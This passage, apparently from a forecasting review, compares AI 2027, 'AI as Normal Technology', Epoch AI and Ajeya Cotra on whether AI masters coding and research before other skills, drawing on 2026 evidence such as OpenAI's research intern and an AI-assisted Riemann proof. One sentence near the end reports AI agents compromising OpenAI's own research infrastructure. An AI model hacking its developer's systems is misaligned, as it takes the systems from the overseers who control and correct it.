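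This is a bigger obstacle to ASI than to TED-AI. The best diagnosticians learned from textbooks, colleagues and their own patients, and hospitals have recorded much of this knowledge. Matching them therefore doesn't require experience that humanity lacks, but an AI might need such experience to surpass them by twice the gap between the best and the median diagnostician, unless the existing records contain a great deal that people have missed.

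### Narayanan and Kapoor on learning by doing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay presents AI as "normal technology", think the pace of AI progress depends on how quickly AI gains experience in the real world. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. In this view, companies have to get AI into use before they can improve it much further, and adoption can go only as fast as people adapt.

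Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. Better software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which led to better software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar cycle in hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and each round of testing could be only somewhat larger than the one before. They expect similarly slow progress where knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy. They think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

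The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues that even self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles that lie outside the system. On this view, AI could still automate AI research before most other fields, but getting from there to every cognitive task would take decades, compared with about a month in *AI 2027*.

They also doubt that every field has room for superintelligence. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections depend heavily on chance, and they think good forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. If many fields are like this, TED-AI would be possible but ASI, as the AI Futures Project defines it, would not, because no AI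 could be far enough above the best human.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, some of them in ten or twenty hours. They argue that self-driving cars took two decades because the software learned inefficiently, which better algorithms could improve. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years a teenager has already spent learning to see, judge distances and guess what other people will do. But it does show that progress as slow as that of self-driving cars is not inevitable.

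They make a similar argument about social knowledge. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and they ask how efficient a learner would have to be to learn something useful from that many. This is a fair answer for persuasion, where each conversation shows a response within minutes. It is less convincing for economic policy, because conversations can't show the result of a policy that nobody has tried.

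Alexander and his co-authors argue that people have repeatedly mistaken the current best forecasters for the limit. A sceptic would have named professional pundits as the limit in 1980, individual "superforecasters" in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this misreads them, since they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability and expect it to keep rising. The history is good evidence against a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is room for the very large gap that ASI requires, and Alexander and his co-authors concede that forecasting may have little room left.

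In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of the July 2025 CSET workshop, where participants found no strong disagreements about the near term in two days of looking. The signatories define "strong AGI", which is close to TED-AI, as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and cooperates at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can.

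They agree that AI will behave like other technologies until then. If AI automates one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, and progress will speed up without exploding. (In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team adds that this may stop being true somewhat earlier, especially if AI matches top humans at most jobs long before it matches them at every job.) They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

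Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a company can build strong AGI in the laboratory, because it will need feedback from the real world. *AI 2027* forecasts rapid progress towards strong AGI once AI has fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. This gives their view a reasonably clear test, although automated AI research would refute it only if AI quickly became skilled in other fields too.

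All of them thought AI might still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. An AI with such gaps could be an excellent researcher but would not be reliable enough to replace people in most jobs. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely".

### Broad automation before research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute a different premise, that general skill will arrive after research skill. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect other abilities to improve while AI masters research, but to lag behind by varying amounts.

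To show how much a researcher's job involves, they went through 14 tasks that a US government database lists for medical scientists. They judged that abstract reasoning, including coding, mathematics and writing, would be enough for only six of the tasks, and for only one of the five most important. The task rated most important is following safety procedures with toxic materials. They argue that an AI able to do all 14 could already do many jobs that are more routine.

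Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers, who work on computers and handle no toxic materials. The argument works better without the laboratory skills. Erdil and Barnett also mention carrying out complex projects over a long time, working with other people, and using ordinary software, all of which an automated accountant or project manager would need too. The research system from Kapoor's group at Princeton fell short in a similar way when it left much of its time unused. If such general abilities are the last ones AI needs to automate AI research, acquiring them would also allow it to automate much office work at the same time. Jobs that demand less of these abilities might even be automated first.

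Erdil and Barnett also argue on economic grounds that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary work than by building a brilliant research assistant. They estimate that research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US labour productivity since 1988, or roughly a fifth. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

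That claim is about value, and the most valuable use of AI need not come first. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of the value may eventually come from outside research, but reply that automated research would unlock huge capabilities in a short time. A company might automate its own researchers first so that it can sell automated accountants later. But revenue still affects the order, because a company that depends on selling office agents has reason to train them in office work now.

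The other part of their case is that automated AI researchers would run short of experiments. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Below 1, a shortage of one input limits output however much there is of the other. For labour and capital in US manufacturing, Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7. If researchers and experiments in AI had the same elasticity and began with equal weight, even an infinite number of researchers could raise output only by a factor of

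$$0.5^{-0.7/0.3} \approx 5$$

The company could not then reach a SIAR's 250-fold speed-up until it got more chips, and getting many more would mean automating a good part of the economy. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. The formula also treats a better researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of the gain to come from better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments are a constraint but think the constraint will be weaker.

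If Erdil and Barnett are right, the public will have warning of AI's larger effects, because waves of automation will disrupt working life before AI transforms science. They also expect progress to depend mainly on building more computing capacity. Both expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work. In another essay for Epoch AI, Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated.

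### Chips, factories and Cotra's six milestones

Definitions that count only cognitive tasks leave out the factories that AI depends on. Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 forecast AI progress from estimates of the brain's computing power, includes factories in her scheme on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She asks what would happen to a sector if its human workers vanished.

Without people, farm output would fall to zero, however much tractors add to the harvest when people drive them. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone could produce something, even if very little. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can at best agree with the computer's every move.

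Cotra applies these three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones. AI production covers chips, chip factories, the machines that equip them, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She thought AI research was already very close to adequacy, and that parity might follow a couple of years later. She expected parity to bring research supremacy within another year, because it would give the world the equivalent of millions of AI researchers instead of thousands.

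The AI that emerged would learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data, including the skills for mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots. Reaching the production milestones would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Cotra thus accepts that research skill leads to other skills, but she also accounts for the time it takes to build things.

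Cotra's research parity is a much weaker milestone than a SAR. A company could reach it while its best scientists still chose every important question, as long as it would rather lose those scientists than its AI. Production supremacy, however, goes beyond the definition of ASI in one respect, because Cotra thinks it would imply supremacy at practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, such as launching a rocket or winning a war.

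Forecasters disagree widely about the pace of the physical steps. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra said that AI able to sustain itself without people would more likely than not exist within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate was 50 years.

Greenblatt borrowed the idea of parity for his own forecasts, which he finished revising in March 2026. He defines parity as the point when firing every human in a field would be better than going back to the AI of 2020. The table gives his medians and Cotra's, as he reports them.

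| Milestone | Cotra | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| TED-AI | – | About 3.5 years after his date for research parity |
| Parity across the AI supply chain | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 (including the ability to win wars) |

The 3.5-year gap is the difference between two medians, and it overstates the wait Greenblatt expects. If research parity arrives before 2035, his median time from then to TED-AI is about 1.75 years. Both figures are far longer than the few months in *AI 2027* between a SAR and superintelligence. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because people still do some of the work at research parity. Greenblatt also warned that his views were unstable, and he made these forecasts months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

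His dates for TED-AI and supply-chain parity are close together, but he does not expect both to arrive at the same time. In comments on his Redwood Research post, he explains that their order depends on how fast AI improves. If takeoff is fast, AI will outdo the top experts before anyone has built enough robots. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robots, unlike software, are physical objects that nobody can simply copy.

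If takeoff is slow, there will be time to build robots in large numbers, and AI does not have to be brilliant to run them, because a mine or a chip factory mostly needs competent workers. Industry and armies could then depend more on AI than on people while the best human diagnosticians and negotiators were still better than any machine. Greenblatt thinks TED-AI would probably follow soon afterwards, because an economy run by robots would grow quickly.

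## Whether capabilities have arrived in the forecast order

As of early December 2026, no company had reported an AI that could replace all its coders, so even the first milestone in *AI 2027* was still to come. For now, we can only check how fast AI is approaching that milestone and whether coding is ahead of the rest of AI research.

### How the authors grade AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, is the most detailed check, and it comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario. It converts each numerical prediction into a pace. If the scenario has a quantity reaching some level after ten months and it really takes twenty, the pace is 50%. The group averaged the results by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Weighting all 15 predictions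 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In August the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and got 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Some of the increase may come from changes in method. The group dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, at least one of which was too high. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

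The AI Futures Project also had to decide what counted as its prediction. In February, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the project had shared, which contained an error. The project published both numbers, but a reader who had seen only the graph would reasonably use the lower one.

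An average pace of progress does not show whether milestones are arriving in the forecast order. If coding advanced at the scenario's full speed and research judgement at half speed, the average would be 75%, the same as if the two speeds were swapped. But human scientists would spend a long time directing AI coders in the first case and hardly any time in the second.

The authors called the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", "very on-point". In February they had written that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research. These comments fit a forecast that puts coding first, but they are impressions rather than measurements.

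They counted the mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes getting chips a high priority, as more of a miss, because they thought they would have heard if that had happened. Their biggest error was expecting public attention to AI to rise. The survey they tracked showed no increase, though they now wonder whether it was the right survey. Neither miss concerns what AI can do, so neither counts against the order of the milestones.

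The research speed-up matters more for the order, and both gradings put it behind pace, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In *AI 2027*, the speed-up reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's November assessment of Anthropic implies that AI was making software there improve about 2.4 times as fast, so Anthropic may have overtaken the scenario since the August grading.

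Outside gradings are less detailed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months, but relied on the authors' own figure of 70% to 90% for the overall pace. He also compared revenue with the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. This is good evidence that *AI 2027* did not exaggerate AI's commercial success, but it has little bearing on which skill comes first.

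### The remote worker and the research intern

*Situational Awareness* is harder to grade because its main deadline has not passed. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the essay treats AGI as a political event and also forecasts it for 2027. In Aschenbrenner's main account, the drop-in remote worker and the automated researcher arrive together.

The drop-in remote worker does not seem close. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted which tasks AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and in August she reviewed the results in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She was confident that no AI had organised a typical 100-guest wedding by itself, including finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and keeping a seating chart. She couldn't tell whether AI could manage a child's birthday party for about 20. A remote worker should find both jobs easy, since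 they consist mostly of messages, bookings and changes of plan.

Firms have also begun paying heavily for AI without waiting for the remote worker, although Aschenbrenner thought they might wait. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July. Businesses have evidently found plenty of uses for AI that still needs supervision.

OpenAI set public deadlines for the automated researcher. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals of an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

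On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had met the first goal, an AI research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

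OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

OpenAI's token counts are weaker evidence than they first appear that AI takes over implementing experiments before it takes over choosing them. A one-page plan can lead to thousands of lines of code, so planning would make up a tiny fraction of the output even if agents did all of it. OpenAI also says that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is stronger evidence for that order.

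These results fit Aschenbrenner's main account less well than his slower variant, in which the automated engineer comes before the automated researcher. OpenAI's two goals follow a similar order, with well-defined tasks first and the researcher's job second.

Even if OpenAI meets the second goal, it may not have built a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because it describes its aim as an automated researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI could also miss the date by choice. At the time of the intern announcement, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

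### Famous theorems before automated research

AI produced a top-level result in mathematics while people were still directing AI research. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than $n$.

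On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the hypothesis, long the most prominent open question in mathematics, concerns where a certain function equals zero and, more deeply, how the prime numbers are distributed.

Few people expected this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In August, Planned Obsolescence rated progress in mathematics well ahead of Cotra's January forecasts, but progress in practical organising only roughly on track.

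None of this contradicts the forecast order, which covers the steps of AI research and then all cognitive tasks taken together. An AI that excels at proving theorems but can't run a research programme is neither a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) nor a superintelligence.

AI's success in mathematics weakens one part of the explanation for the forecast order, which is that AI will surpass experts in other fields by first mastering AI research. People at AI companies, with some help from AI, trained models that could solve the most famous problems in mathematics before AI had mastered AI research. The same may happen in other fields if their results are as easy to check as a proof.

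The Riemann proof shows how much checking matters. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

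People therefore had to understand only what Alpöge had proved, not how. AI research often has no such shortcut.

In the same project, Alpöge also tried to get Claude to write a proof that people could read, which a computer couldn't check. The result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it "slop" and did not share it. Because the model and the problem were the same, this comparison is cleaner than most, and it supports the idea that AI masters checkable work first. However, the argument might be too large for anyone to write up readably. Quanta Magazine quotes a number theorist who thought it contained essentially all the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge expects others to simplify it, perhaps very soon.

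Some mathematicians think the missing explanation matters most. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which this proof does not answer (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Human experts have, however, been able to explain an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

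AI's early success in mathematics may be due partly to the effort companies have put into it, as well as to easy checking. At OpenAI, for example, the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck leads work on the subject. But proofs earn AI companies far less than coding tools do, so commercial pressure is a weaker explanation for progress in mathematics than in coding.

It is less clear whether these results show research taste. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Bubeck says the model behind the Erdős result "did not invent something fundamentally new". It applied known tools where nobody seems to have used them before. TasteVal found a similar pattern in AI research, where most of the models' best submissions combined known methods. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thinks AI's advantage is partly that it can explore difficult ground for longer without getting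 overwhelmed.

Still, writing a long proof means choosing between many possible routes, and AI can now often do this alone. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, almost all of which came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine. The Riemann proof took much more guidance, with Alpöge using his expertise to steer Claude through repeated attempts.

In both famous cases, the AI also started from a question that a great mathematician had already asked. Bernhard Riemann's question was 167 years old, and generations of mathematicians had agreed that it was worth answering. A SAR would have to find such questions itself, and in the tests of research taste, AI did worst at choosing questions. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that AI can work through a hard problem with a checkable answer, but little evidence that it can tell which problems matter.

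Hacking also fits the forecast order. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, predicted that it would matter early. In February the AI Futures Project was unsure how well AI could hack without human help, but by 20 July OpenAI had discovered that AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure.

### The milestones still ahead

So far, events can test only the first step of the order, and only in part. At the companies that have published evidence, AI is further along in coding than in choosing research questions, as *AI 2027* predicted. But nobody yet knows whether AI will finish automating coding while human scientists are still needed.

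There is no record for the steps from SAR to superintelligence, because no AI does all of AI research. The next table shows when each milestone would arrive if progress continued at the pace the authors estimated in August. At pace $p$, a milestone that comes $m$ months after April 2025 in the story would arrive $m/p$ months after that date.

| Milestone | Date in the story | At 90% of the pace | At 70% of the pace |
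|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | March 2027 | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | November 2027 | August 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 | February 2028 | December 2028 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | December 2027 | March 2028 | January 2029 |

At 75% of the pace, the AI Futures Project expects the automated coder in mid-2027, a few months before the more demanding superhuman coder. Its November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 fits only the faster end of the table.

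The dates come from stretching the forecast timeline evenly, which keeps events in the same sequence, so they are not independent evidence about the order. They also assume a constant pace through a period when AI is supposed to be speeding up research. In February, the AI Futures Project calculated that slower growth in chips and staff would delay the whole takeoff by six months to a year.

The first real test of the order will come when a leading AI company no longer needs its programmers. If the company still depends on its scientists to choose what to study for months afterward, automated coding will have arrived as a distinct stage before automated research, but not if the same model can replace both groups. The last step will take longer to test, because it requires seeing whether an AI that has taken over AI research soon matches the best diagnosticians and negotiators as well.
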